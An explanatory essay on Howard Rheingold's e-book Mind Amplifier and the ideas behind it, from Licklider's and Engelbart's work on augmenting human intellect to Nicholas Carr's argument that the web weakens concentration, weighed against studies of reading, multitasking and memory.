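# Howard Rheingold's Mind Amplifier (2012): Can Digital Tools Make Us Smarter?

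## What is Mind Amplifier, and which older program does it revive?

*Mind Amplifier: Can Our Digital Tools Make Us Smarter?* is an e-book of about 60 pages by the American writer Howard Rheingold. TED Books, the imprint of the TED conferences, published it in September 2012. The format let Rheingold include features he had long wanted in his books, such as embedded videos and definitions that appear when the reader rolls over a term. He used the e-book as the text for a course on what he called Think-Know Tools. These details come from his note in Boing Boing's *Howard Rheingold's Mind Amplifier ebook*, which also includes TED's blurb. In the blurb, TED asks how people could become smarter by designing and using digital media mindfully, rather than whether the web is making them stupid, a question popularized by the critic Nicholas Carr.

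A mind amplifier, in Rheingold's use, is a tool that extends what people can think, communicate or do together, such as writing or a computer. He traces his interest to 1968, when he wrote his thesis at Reed College on brain biofeedback (showing people a live reading of their brain activity so they can learn to change it) and the future of consciousness. His later books, which he lists on Gray Area's *Howard Rheingold* page, cover lucid dreaming, virtual reality and online communities. The book that led to *Mind Amplifier* was *Tools for Thought* (Rheingold, 1985), a history of computers as aids to thinking. In the introduction to its revised edition, Rheingold (2000) wrote that nobody can guess where mind-amplifying technology is going without understanding where it came from.

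Much of it came from two men writing in the early 1960s, when a computer filled a room and few people expected to sit in front of one.

### Licklider times himself thinking

J.C.R. Licklider was an American psychologist who later funded much of the early work on interactive computing from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the 1950s he looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific work, the kind of record that factories kept of manual labor, and found none. So he tried to log his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, as he recounted in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He soon found that his main activity was keeping records. A full log would have had to include the time he spent on each entry, which would have required endless further entries, so he recorded less detail than he had planned.

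He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but he saw the relations as soon as the graphs were finished. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the data comparable before he could read off the answer in a few seconds. He was more embarrassed to find that he had often chosen what to work on by how much clerical labor it would take.

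This is thin evidence, as Licklider knew. He studied only himself, and he hoped (but doubted) that he was untypical. The 85 percent figure also depends on counting all the plotting as preparation. We cannot tell from a log of hours whether the plotting helped teach him to read a finished graph so quickly.

Licklider's remedy was a partnership he called man-computer symbiosis. He took the word symbiosis from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close union, and gave the example of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses, judge the results, and handle the rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs, and do the routine work between decisions. It could also help with diagnosis and with recognizing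 what was relevant, but only in a secondary role.

None of this was possible with the computers of 1960, which could solve only problems that somebody had already formulated in full. Licklider asked readers to imagine directing a battle with one. The commander would formulate the problem today and spend tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the machine would take 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, but the battle would already be over. Licklider wanted a computer that could help while a person was still formulating the problem.

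He expected the partnership to end eventually, and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

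### Engelbart's system: a person, tools, language, methods and training

Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer and former Navy radar technician, had been sketching interactive computer systems since the early 1950s. At the Stanford Research Institute in California, he spent two years on a study that, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, his employer and the Air Force jointly funded. In the resulting report, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), he set out to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for the purpose at hand, and solve it. The gains he counted were faster or deeper understanding, some understanding of situations that had been too complex, faster or better solutions, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. He was thinking of the professional problems of diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers,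 whether those problems lasted twenty minutes or twenty years.

There is no computer in that definition. Engelbart's starting point was that everyone who functions in a modern society is augmented already. A person from a culture without cars or libraries has the same senses, muscles and brain as a city-dweller, yet cannot drive through traffic or request a book. The difference lies in what Engelbart called augmentation means, and he sorted them into four classes. His running example was the writing of an office memo:

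- Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols. For the memo these might be pencil and paper.
- Language covers the concepts into which a person divides the world, as well as the symbols attached to them. "Memorandum" is one such concept, with a name.
- Methodology is the way a person organizes the work: planning first, then developing the material, composing, copying and distributing.
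- Training brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they work in practice.

Engelbart's unit of analysis was the whole system he called H-LAM/T, for "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained". Licklider had divided the labor between the person and the computer, while Engelbart treated them as one system that also included the person's habits and vocabulary.

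He studied the parts together because he saw any piece of intellectual work as a hierarchy of smaller processes, in which a change near the bottom can affect the levels above. Pencil strokes make letters, letters make text, text goes into a memo, and the memo may be one step in organizing a committee or changing a policy.

Engelbart illustrated this with an imaginary typewriter that printed in specially coded ink. By sweeping a stylus over a line of old text, the writer could make the machine type that line again. At first this only saves retyping. But when a new draft takes little effort, the writer can put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them afterwards. Easy rearranging then makes it practical to keep more elaborate working files and follow more complicated trains of thought, so the writer's methods change. Changes also spread downward, because a new high-level method can make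 a low-level skill useful that had been pointless until then. An engineer would miss most of the machine's value by judging it on typing speed, or by giving it to a typist with instructions to carry on as before.

Engelbart used "augmentation" to mean improving tools, methods and training together to raise a person's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He thought the four means had always shaped one another as they evolved, but slowly, as new equipment gradually reached the market and people adjusted a little at a time. He argued that a deliberate research effort could greatly speed up this evolution.

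### The pencil and the brick

The report contains one experiment, which Engelbart ran to support a hypothesis he had adapted from the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. Whorf had argued that the structure of a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart added that the physical means people have for handling symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. He could not easily test this with a better pencil, so he and his colleagues made a pencil harder to use by tying it to a brick, then timed themselves writing the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization".

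| Means of writing | Time for the sentence | Compared with an ordinary pencil |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds | about a third |
| Ordinary pencil, cursive | 20 seconds | the same |
| Pencil tied to a brick, cursive | 65 seconds | just over three times |
| Pencil tied to a brick, large letters | 42 seconds | about twice |

Writing quickly with the brick meant writing larger, which used more paper, and writing the sentence just twice tired the hand. Engelbart then considered what would have happened if people had never had a handier writing tool than the brick. Governments and merchants would have kept fewer records, or different ones. Long written arguments and calculations would have taken so much effort that fewer people would have attempted them, and the script would probably have evolved to save motion. In a later talk quoted in Roach's *Writing Bricks* (2024), Engelbart called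 it "only a matter of happenstance" that the scale of human bodies and tools allows people to write as fast as they do.

The timings establish only that a clumsy tool slows a writer down. The part about commerce and government is a thought experiment, from which Engelbart claimed only a little intuitive support. In terms of his own framework, the 65-second figure also mixes a bad artifact with missing training, because the writer was not trained to write with a brick. Somebody who had written with bricks since childhood would have been faster, perhaps by a lot. Still, the experiment held the writer's brain constant across all four rows.

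### Better machines, neglected training

Engelbart got his laboratory with funding from ARPA. By Rheingold's account, the agency offered about a million dollars in 1964 for a computer and half a million a year for research, and by 1968 seventeen people were building the system and using it for their own work. They found it hardest to adjust to new ways of working. That autumn Engelbart demonstrated the system to several thousand computer specialists in San Francisco. He used his right hand to move a mouse, which he and his team had invented, and his left to enter commands on a device with five keys.

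The mouse became widely used. According to TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart*, keyboards like Engelbart's five-key one, on which users press several keys at once, never caught on because people have to learn them.

When Rheingold interviewed Engelbart for *Tools for Thought*, Engelbart complained that both the computer establishment and the computer revolutionaries still cared about how the amplifier worked, when what mattered was what the amplified minds could accomplish. Nearly two decades later, in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2002) praised fifty years of "truly tremendous progress" in computing but told his audience that the substantial gains had still not come. He partly blamed the belief that an easy product is a good one. A tricycle is easier to ride than a bicycle, he argued, but learning to balance brings enormous benefits. He had recently heard that a leading search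 website was withholding some of its more powerful tools because test users found them difficult.

Sam Hahn, a software executive who had chaired Engelbart's Bootstrap Alliance, made the complaint most bluntly. He wrote in Landau and Clegg's *The Engelbart Hypothesis* (2009) that computing capacity had grown by multiple orders of magnitude while people had barely got better at collaborating. In terms of Engelbart's H-LAM/T framework, artifacts had advanced much faster than language, methodology and training.

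Hahn offered no measurement of those skills, and Engelbart's evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his anecdotes even weakens the case against easy tools. He told the 2002 audience that the early web browser Mosaic could do much less than the commercial document viewers of its day, but it was free, reached the whole web, and brought people closer to the collaboration he wanted. So a less capable tool that many people use can sometimes achieve more than a powerful one that few own or master. But the anecdote hardly affects the larger point that almost nobody was designing the training alongside the machine.

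In his chapter of Landau and Clegg's book, Rheingold repeated Engelbart's lament that people concentrate on the mouse and the personal computer and overlook the larger vision of language, artifacts, methodology and training. *Mind Amplifier* followed three years later, and its blurb covers using digital media as well as designing them. It also calls for people to direct the evolution of intellectual augmentation systematically, which is nearly what Engelbart proposed in 1962. Rheingold describes the book's subject as the "psycho-social-technological facets of augmenting human intellect", which makes technology one part of three. He also used the book to teach a course on thinking with digital tools, which is one way to provide some of the training that Engelbart said people overlooked.

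### With the tool and without it

"Smarter" in the book's subtitle can refer to aided performance, which is how well a person does a task while using a tool, or to unaided ability, which is how well the same person does once the tool is gone.

Engelbart's definition concerns the first. He initially rejected the term "intelligence amplification", which he credited to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, because he hoped to match existing human intelligence better to its problems, not to make people more intelligent. He accepted the term during the study, on the understanding that it implied no attempt to raise "native human intelligence". He wrote that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system. By that standard, augmentation succeeds when an architect uses a computer to solve a design problem they could not have solved on paper, even if they are no more capable than before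 without the computer.

The distinction between the two is less clear than it looks, though. A power cut can take away only one of Engelbart's four means, the artifacts, because language, methods and training stay in the person's head. Engelbart gave the example of a shepherd who can remember that he has twenty-seven sheep instead of what each one looks like. The number is an aid to thought that nobody can take from him. Years of working with a tool might also leave a person with new concepts and habits, or might let an old skill lapse from lack of practice. Engelbart's hypothesis about symbols implies that the tool will change how its user thinks, but not that every change will be an improvement.

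Licklider's graphs are a small example of the same problem. If plotting by hand was only drudgery, he lost nothing by giving it to a machine. But plotting may also have taught him what data look like, in which case a younger scientist who never plots might do more work with the machine and understand less without it. Much of the later dispute, including Carr's side of it, is about this second possibility. A finding that people do better while using a tool does not show whether they understand less without it.

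## How does Rheingold argue that digital tools could make people smarter?

Only the opening pages and the blurb of *Mind Amplifier* are freely available, but Rheingold made much the same case in essays and interviews from 2010 onward. Taken together, they give an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Speech, writing and print changed what people could think and what they could do together.
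2. The effects depended on how well people knew how to use each medium, and on the society they lived in.
3. People can teach that know-how, and they can redesign the tools.
4. So people should deliberately direct the development of their thinking tools.

Rheingold wanted the book to reach people who build such tools. In Dawson's podcast interview *Howard Rheingold on human cooperation* (2023), he explained that engineering schools do not teach how language and thinking tools evolved together.

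### Why the same tool can have different effects

Rheingold treats culture as a ratchet. Once somebody in a tribe works out how to make fire, the whole tribe and later generations can learn it and add other discoveries, such as that cooked meat is easier to digest. Knowledge builds up this way much faster than bodies evolve, and writing and print let it build up among people who never meet. Computers could also help a person thinking alone. Rheingold cites the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. He adds a suggestion from Xerox PARC, the California laboratory where much of the modern personal computer took shape, that a screen could hold some of the rest.

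The tool does not determine the outcome, though. When the media scholar Henry Jenkins, in *How Did Howard Rheingold Get So "Net Smart"?*, asked him in 2012 why people find it so hard to think of new media in terms of choices, Rheingold pointed to movable type. Chinese and Korean inventors had it before Gutenberg, but China had a strong central government, while Europe had dozens of warring states, a Protestant theology of individual Bible-reading, and a commercial printing trade. The example is fair, but the medium also differed, since printing in Chinese required thousands of characters and printing in Latin only a few dozen. We therefore cannot tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from society.

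In Rheingold's more recent examples, users changed a medium that others had invented. Network engineers invented text messaging, and teenage girls turned it into a global medium once they found that their parents could not overhear. Early Twitter users invented the retweet and the hashtag, which the company later built into the service.

He also tried to teach the know-how. According to Boing Boing's *Rheingold U* (2011), his online course "Introduction to Mind Amplifiers" ran twice in early 2011, with live sessions, forums, blogs and wikis. *Howard Rheingold's Social Media Literacies Syllabus* sets out goals for high-school students, such as judging the accuracy of what they find online. The course and syllabus show that somebody can teach these skills, but not how much students retain or whether it changes how they think.

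### McLuhan, Illich and Ostrom

Rheingold told Boing Boing that he had been wanting to "connect the dots between McLuhan, Engelbart, Illich, and Ostrom". Engelbart gave him the H-LAM/T system, in which the tool is only one part. McLuhan wrote about what a tool does to its user, Illich about whose purposes it serves, and Ostrom about how a group can look after something it shares.

Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian media theorist, argued in *Understanding Media* (1964) that a medium changes its users whatever content it carries. On this view, a tool might alter how people think as well as how fast they work. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the premise that know-how shapes the outcome. UC Berkeley's *History of Information* (2015), a course syllabus, lists McLuhan's book under technological determinism, the view that technology alone drives social change. Rheingold rejects that view.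 He told Jenkins that scholars had criticized his earlier writing for deterministic language, and that he learned to check whether his wording denied people agency. In his 2010 Edge essay, *Attention Is the Fundamental Literacy*, he takes a middle position, arguing that the internet will inevitably influence how and what people think, but that the influence need not be destructive.

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, called a tool convivial when it serves the purposes of the person using it. Forbes' *Mind Amplifier* (2012), an article about the book, has "the value of convivial tools" in its headline. Engelbart's list of gains doesn't consider whose purposes a tool serves, and a tool can make a clerk much faster at work that only the clerk's employer wants done. Illich was not enthusiastic about powerful machines, however. In a passage that Chen copied into a notebook,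 in *Ivan Illich (1989) — Tools for Conviviality*, he urged people to "radically reduce our expectations that machines will do our work for us". Licklider, who wanted a machine to plot his graphs, had hoped for nearly the opposite. Anyone who combines their ideas has to decide which work people should keep doing themselves.

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who won the Nobel Prize in economics, studied how groups manage shared resources. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that people will ruin a pasture that nobody owns, because each herder wants to graze as many animals as possible. Ostrom examined cases from irrigation to policing and found groups that managed their shared resources well. Rheingold credits her with seven design principles and describes four of them to Dawson. The group has to decide who belongs, set rules for supplying and using the resource, punish people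 who break the rules, and have a way to change the rules.

Rheingold also thinks of the internet as a commons, and he had seen a small one work. In the 1980s he belonged to the WELL, an early online community that charged about two dollars an hour. When its server became too slow, members prepaid for hours so the company could buy a new one, as he recalled in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 61*. But WELL members had accounts, and most of the early ones lived around San Francisco and went to parties together. The open web has no membership list, so it doesn't meet Ostrom's requirement that a group define who belongs. Her principles may suit a wiki or a forum much better than the web as a whole.

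### A science and a protocol

In the blurb, TED announces two proposals: an applied, interdisciplinary science of mind amplification, and a "protocol" for developing technologies that incorporate empathy, mindfulness and compassion, which TED considers lacking from existing digital mind-tools. The blurb is the only openly available description of the protocol, and it doesn't give the protocol's steps.

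Rheingold has at least indicated which fields the proposed science would draw on. When Dawson brought up the proposal and its concern with emotions and empathy, Rheingold talked about research on cognition, the evolution of language tools and the study of cooperation. He said these together cover the part of thinking tools that is not engineering. These are fields to study, but a science would also need questions that an experiment could answer.

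Others have since begun to assemble something similar under the name "tools for thought", the title of Rheingold's 1985 book. In *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) report on a Tools for Thought workshop at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. They describe an "emerging science" of how generative AI affects thought, but still ask which theories and metrics it needs. Crichton (2026), in *Curriculum for Tools for Thought*, had not yet seen a textbook on the subject and was designing an undergraduate course himself. So Rheingold had identified a real gap in 2012, and much of it remained in 2026.

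Some readers wanted *Mind Amplifier* to say more about its proposals. In the most detailed review on Goodreads, written in Portuguese in January 2013, Artur Coelho found the chapters on language, the alphabet and early computing fascinating, but the answer to the title's question strangely elusive. He wrote that Rheingold only touches on his proposals, perhaps because the book is so short. Coelho lists five strands: metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking), abstraction, socially amplified cognition, collective intelligence, and stigmergic collaboration, in which people coordinate by building on the traces others leave in a shared work. Another reviewer felt that the argument got lost. Bill Seitz called the book good for newcomers but probably redundant for anyone who had read Engelbart and Illich. The book's 124 Goodreads ratings average about 3.6 out of five stars.

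### Five literacies and an index card

Mindfulness is the part of the protocol that Rheingold had already worked out in practice. He treats it as one of several literacies, by which he means the skill of using a medium together with the community of people who share that skill. The only person on earth with a fishing rod would be tremendously empowered, he wrote, while the only person who could read and write would mostly be frustrated. Rheingold (2010), in *Attention, and Other 21st-Century Social Media Literacies*, names five:

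- Attention is the habit of noticing where the mind goes, and of choosing whether to focus it or let it range.
- Participation means making and sharing things in a way that is valuable to others as well as to oneself.
- Collaboration means doing things together that were too difficult or expensive before these media existed.
- Network awareness is an understanding of how technical and social networks work, including who controls them.
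- Critical consumption, or "crap detection" (he credits the phrase to Hemingway), means finding out who wrote something, what their sources were and what other people think of them.

He considers attention fundamental to the other four, and he practiced it with his students. At the start of a course, he had them shut their laptops, close their eyes for 60 seconds and just notice where their minds went. In another exercise, he let a class of about forty keep up to five laptops open at a time. If a sixth opened, everyone had to close theirs for the rest of the session, and he left the students to work out how to manage the limit. The exercise is a small version of Hardin's pasture, although Rheingold presents it only as a way to make students aware of their attention.

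In the Edge essay, Rheingold describes three decisions he makes when handling links in his own work. He first decides whether a headline deserves any of his attention, then whether to open the link in a browser tab because it will be worth his time tomorrow, and finally whether to bookmark it for some future use. His bookmarks are public and tagged by subject, so other people researching the same topic can use them.

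Rheingold used an index card to guide these decisions. Each day he wrote two or three objectives on a new card, in a few large words, and put it under his main screen. When he occasionally noticed it, he asked himself whether what he was doing online matched those objectives, "and whether that matters, and why". For example, if the card said "finish the chapter on printing", he might read an article about medieval paper mills at once, but leave one about a new phone in a tab for later or skip it. He told Jenkins that the habit was cumbersome at first but soon became almost automatic.

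The card illustrates Engelbart's point that a cheap artifact can matter a lot when it comes with a method and some training. But the evidence is again one man's observation of himself, like Licklider's log of his working hours. Rheingold suspected that these skills are easier to learn than long division, and he urged researchers and educators to study them more systematically. Professional writers may also be unusual, since he developed his methods because he was paid only when he produced words. Many people browsing the web in the evening don't have that pressure or a list of objectives.

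### Can anyone steer a thinking tool?

Rheingold chooses not to argue about a technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence outruns human control, and this keeps the book focused on tools that people use. In the opening pages he concedes that technical fixes create new problems and that some harms of a technology appear only when masses of people use it. The second concession is awkward for his conclusion, because Engelbart's laboratory could discover in a few years how hard it was to learn a new way of working, but no laboratory of that size could have discovered what happens when a billion people share a network.

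Rheingold was the founding executive editor of HotWired, *Wired* magazine's online publication, which ran what he calls the first banner ad. Few people at the time had thought harder about where the medium was going, but he recalled on The Jim Rutt Show that he and his colleagues did not realize the ad would lead to companies tracking what people do online so that they can sell their attention to advertisers.

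Rheingold himself says that empires used writing for accounting for hundreds of years, perhaps thousands, before somebody found other uses for it. The clerks who kept those accounts were not trying to make philosophy or novels possible. Text messaging and the hashtag also became popular because users solved small problems of their own. These examples support the claim that tools change thinking and that users influence how, but they give little support to the idea that anybody can direct the process.

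People may also have less time to adjust now. Donald (2014), in *The Digital Era*, argues that brain and culture evolved together in a way that kept the rate of change within tolerable limits, and that digital media could seriously breach those limits. If he is right, people's eventual adaptation to writing is weak evidence that they will adapt to the web.

Rheingold's best general answer is that fatalism can be self-fulfilling. He told Jenkins that trying to solve a serious problem does not guarantee success, but that people who believe outside forces have already decided the outcome will almost certainly fail. This is a sensible reason to try, and he presents it only as that.

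Rheingold has a stronger answer in the history of the personal computer, where a small group steered a thinking tool on purpose at least once. He told Dawson that neither IBM nor the telephone company would have built a machine to think with. It took military money, university scientists and a few dreamers who wanted one for themselves. But Rheingold calls this a rare convergence, and the group had much more success with the machine than with the training.

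### What would count as smarter?

Rheingold's subtitle asks whether digital tools can make us smarter, but he gives no measure that would settle the question. The closest he comes is quoting Engelbart's list of gains, such as faster understanding and better solutions, in the Edge essay. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025), a paper on reasoning with AI, quotes a shorter standard from Engelbart, which is showing "more of what can be called intelligence than an unaided human could." Researchers could test much of this by giving the same problem to people with and without a tool. But Engelbart called the gains a mixture and did not say how to weigh them, so it is unclear whether a tool that produces faster but worse solutions would count as making people smarter.

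Group work makes it harder to say whether digital tools make people smarter. In 2007 the computer scientist Jim Gray disappeared while sailing off San Francisco. His friends divided images of the ocean into half a million pieces and posted them online, where about 12,000 volunteers searched them in a couple of days but didn't find him. Rheingold uses the search as an example of collaboration. No individual could have done it, but none of the volunteers needed to become smarter to take part.

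The literacies can improve what people do unaided. Somebody who has learned to check an author's sources can still do it in a library with no computer, whereas the ocean search was aided performance. Rheingold's case covers both kinds of gain. The index card adds a third standard: whether people do what they set out to do and still think it was worth doing. This fits Illich's idea of a tool that serves its user's own purposes, but only the person who wrote the card can judge whether the day met the standard.

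## Does the web weaken thinking, as Nicholas Carr argued?

Carr, a technology writer and former *Harvard Business Review* editor, wrote that long books used to absorb him for hours, but now his attention drifted after two or three pages. *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (Carr, 2008) blamed the decade he had spent skipping from link to link online. Friends and bloggers, including a pathologist who could no longer get through *War and Peace*, had similar complaints. Carr admitted that anecdotes don't prove much and that the long-term experiments had not yet been done.

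Carr's main evidence was a University College London study of the computer logs of two British research sites. Visitors typically read a page or two of an article or book before moving on, and they rarely returned to a source. But nobody had kept similar logs of people browsing library shelves in 1980, so the study could not show that reading had changed. The logs also did not record what people did with the articles they saved.

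### Distraction and lasting change

Carr expanded the essay into a book, *The Shallows* (2010), which makes two claims that need different evidence. One is that the web distracts people while they use it, so they understand and remember less. The other is that repeated use changes the brain, so people struggle to concentrate even when the computer is off.

The claim about distraction rests on working memory, which holds whatever a person is conscious of at the moment. To understand a subject, people have to move material from working memory into long-term memory and connect it with what they already know. In *Is the Internet Rotting Our Brains?*, an excerpt from his book, Carr compares this to filling a bathtub with a thimble. He likens a book to one tap that the reader controls, and the web to many taps on full blast. Links add to the load because the reader has to keep deciding whether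 to click. Carr cites several experiments in which links hindered comprehension, according to Open Culture's *Cognitive Consequences*.

Rheingold had hoped that a screen could make up for the limits of working memory. In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Carr said that researchers now put the limit at two to four items, fewer than Miller's seven, and concluded that the web keeps working memory overloaded. They may both be right, because a screen relieves memory when it shows the outline of a chapter but not when it is full of new messages.

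The medium seems to make some difference to reading. *Don't Throw Away Your Printed Books* (Delgado, Vargas, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies with about 170,000 participants and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper than on a screen, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference did not appear in studies that used only stories. A gap that size matters for a student reading a textbook, but it hardly explains why anyone would give up on long novels such as Tolstoy's.

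Carr's case for lasting change is weaker because he mostly inferred it. Adult brains change with practice and people practice skimming for hours a day, so he reasoned that their brains must be changing too. He acknowledged this in interviews, telling Open Culture that "we can assume" biological changes and saying in *Conversation* (LeGro, 2010) that we can "theorize" them. He was less careful in a *Wired* essay, which TriQuarterly quotes, where he wrote that the internet is "literally changing the structure of our brain". Learning to juggle also changes the brain's structure, so Carr needed to show that the change from using the internet harms concentration and that it persists.

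Wordyard's *Carr's The Shallows* (2010) objects that if the brain is so plastic, people should be able to regain what they have lost. Carr's own experience suggests that they can. To write the book, he cut back on email, stopped using his cell phone and dropped his Facebook and Twitter accounts, and he found that his thinking became much calmer and more focused. He later drifted back to his old habits, so the problem sounds more like a bad habit than a lost ability.

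### Rheingold's reply

In August 2012, a month before *Mind Amplifier* came out, Rheingold told Jenkins that Carr and Sherry Turkle, an MIT scholar who studies people's relationships with technology, had eloquently shown the "hidden costs" of social media. He also complained of a moral panic with little or no evidence behind it. On whether digital media are good for people, he said, "It depends on what people know, and how many of them know it."

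The literacies Rheingold teaches benefit others too, so it matters how many people learn them. Someone who checks a rumor before passing it on can avoid misleading everyone it would have reached. On this view, a society could get better or worse results from the same web depending on how many people had learned to use it well.

Rheingold avoided the phrase "rewiring the brain", which he considered an obsolete cliché, but he still relied on the brain's plasticity. He told Jenkins that people can retrain their brains by practicing how they direct their attention, as they do when they learn to read. He credited this point to Maryanne Wolf, the reading researcher whose worries about online reading Carr had quoted in 2008. If practice can teach people to concentrate, it can presumably also teach them to skim. Rheingold and Carr disagreed more about which kind of practice most people would get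 than about how the brain works.

### Discipline against design

Carr disputes the claim that everything depends on how people use a medium. In the prologue to *The Shallows*, he recalls that the broadcasting executive David Sarnoff said much the same about radio and television in 1955, and that McLuhan scoffed at him. Unlike Sarnoff, Rheingold had no fortune to protect, but Carr's objection applies to him too. The companies that run the web earn more when users click more, so people don't encounter it as a neutral tool. Carr wrote in 2008 that slow, concentrated reading is the last thing these companies want to encourage.

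He doubted that individual discipline could do much against this. He told Wright (2010), in *Q&A with Nick Carr*, that programs to block distractions already existed but very few people used them. Many people could not practically unplug because their work and friendships ran through the network. In *Bring Your Own Boundaries*, James Williams, a former Google strategist, illustrated the problem with an imaginary pocket-sized "iTrainer" that learns each user's quirks to capture as much of their time as possible. Users resist it fairly well at first, but it keeps adapting, while Rheingold's index card stays the same until he writes a new one.

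I think this is the best part of Carr's case, and it doesn't depend on any claim about the brain. But it left him with little to recommend. He called himself "something of a fatalist" and advised people who value contemplation to start disconnecting, which takes at least as much discipline as glancing at an index card.

### Pinker and Thompson

In *Mind Over Mass Media* (2010), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker called the alarm misplaced. He accepted that all learning changes the brain's wiring but denied that experience remakes its basic capacities. He also argued that the effects of training are narrow, since people who practice word puzzles get better at word puzzles and almost nothing else. He pointed out that science was flourishing even though scientists were always near their email. For distraction, he recommended self-control, such as turning off Twitter while working.

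Carr replied in *Steven Pinker and the Internet*, a post on his blog Rough Type, that narrow training was exactly his worry. If people improve only at what they practice, hours of skimming will make them good at skimming and give them no practice at sustained reading. He is right about that. But Pinker's point still counts against the more alarming version of Carr's argument, because being out of practice is different from having a damaged brain. The health of science, though, tells us little about everyone else, since scientists spend years in institutions that train them to concentrate.

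Clive Thompson, a technology journalist, argued in *Smarter Than You Think* (2013) that digital tools give people more memory, new ways to collaborate and a reason to think in public. One of his examples is a Brooklyn musician whose answers on the question site Quora came to about 90,000 words in a year. A Los Angeles Times reviewer, in *Clive Thompson's 'Smarter Than You Think' a digital love letter*, saw this as unpaid work for a wealthy start-up and wondered whether efficiency and quick recall were the kinds of intelligence that mattered most. Thompson accepted part of *The Shallows*, saying in a discussion on Product Hunt's *Smarter Than You Think* that Carr was absolutely right about distraction and multitasking. Most of Thompson's own examples are of people using digital tools, so they don't address Carr's worry about what people can do without them.

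### Heavy multitaskers in the laboratory

In the best-known study of multitasking, *Cognitive Control in Media Multitaskers* (2009), Ophir, Nass and Wagner at Stanford asked 262 students how often they used several media at once, then tested those with especially high or low scores. In one task, students had to notice whether a red rectangle had rotated while they ignored blue ones. Heavy multitaskers did worse as the researchers added blue rectangles, but light multitaskers didn't. Switching between classifying numbers and classifying letters also slowed heavy multitaskers by 167 milliseconds more than light ones, which was surprising given how often they switch between media.

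Clifford Nass concluded that heavy multitaskers "can't shut off their multitasking tendencies" even when they have only one thing to do. The study could not establish that, since easily distracted people may choose to multitask more.

Rheingold, who worked down the hall from Nass, had a different objection. The laboratory tasks were unrelated to one another, whereas he might have a research database, a draft and a Twitter conversation open at once, all about the same subject. He reasonably asked whether people could learn to multitask well under those conditions, but his only evidence that they could was his own experience. Carr had quoted the psychologist David Meyer, who thought that, except in rare circumstances, no amount of training would make multitasking as good as doing one thing at a time. Rheingold accepted that he lost some efficiency, but said that help from his network sometimes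 more than made up for it.

The Stanford result has not held up well. In *Cognitive Control in Media Multitaskers: Two Replication Studies and a Meta-Analysis*, Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein (2017) ran 14 tests of whether heavy multitaskers are more distractible. Five gave a significant result in the expected direction, and a stricter analysis supported only two of those. They also pooled 39 results from the literature and found a weak link between multitasking and distractibility, but it was no longer significant after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. People still do worse when they try to do two demanding things at once, but these findings give little evidence that habitual multitasking harms their attention afterwards.

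A randomized trial gives Carr better support. In *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being*, Castelo, Kushlev, Ward and colleagues (2025) had 467 people block the internet on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online with a computer. Their sustained attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of aging. Constant access therefore seems to weaken concentration, but people can reverse the loss in two weeks, so it is not much like permanent rewiring. Only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, which fits Carr's remark to the Rotman School that even modest cutbacks are hard to manage.

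### Remembering where to look

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google Effects on Memory*, tested whether people bother to remember what a computer will store for them. Participants typed 40 trivia statements, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another experiment the computer saved each statement in a named folder, and people remembered 49 percent of the folders but only 23 percent of the statements.

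Later researchers confirmed only some of this. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2018) repeated a different experiment from the same paper. The original results had suggested that hard questions make people think of search engines, but the team did not find this effect. In *Saved Information Is Remembered Less Well Than Deleted Information*, Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people forgot more of what they saved, but only when they had reason to trust the saving process.

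This kind of cognitive offloading (handing a mental task to something outside the head) can also help. Storm and Stone (2015), in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, had people study one list of words and then another. They remembered the second list better if they had been able to save the first. That is close to Rheingold's hope that a screen could hold what the mind cannot. A student who saves her lecture notes may remember less of that lecture but take in more of the next one. These experiments were short, though, so they don't show whether years of relying on search engines weaken memory in general.

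### Can people learn attention and source-checking?

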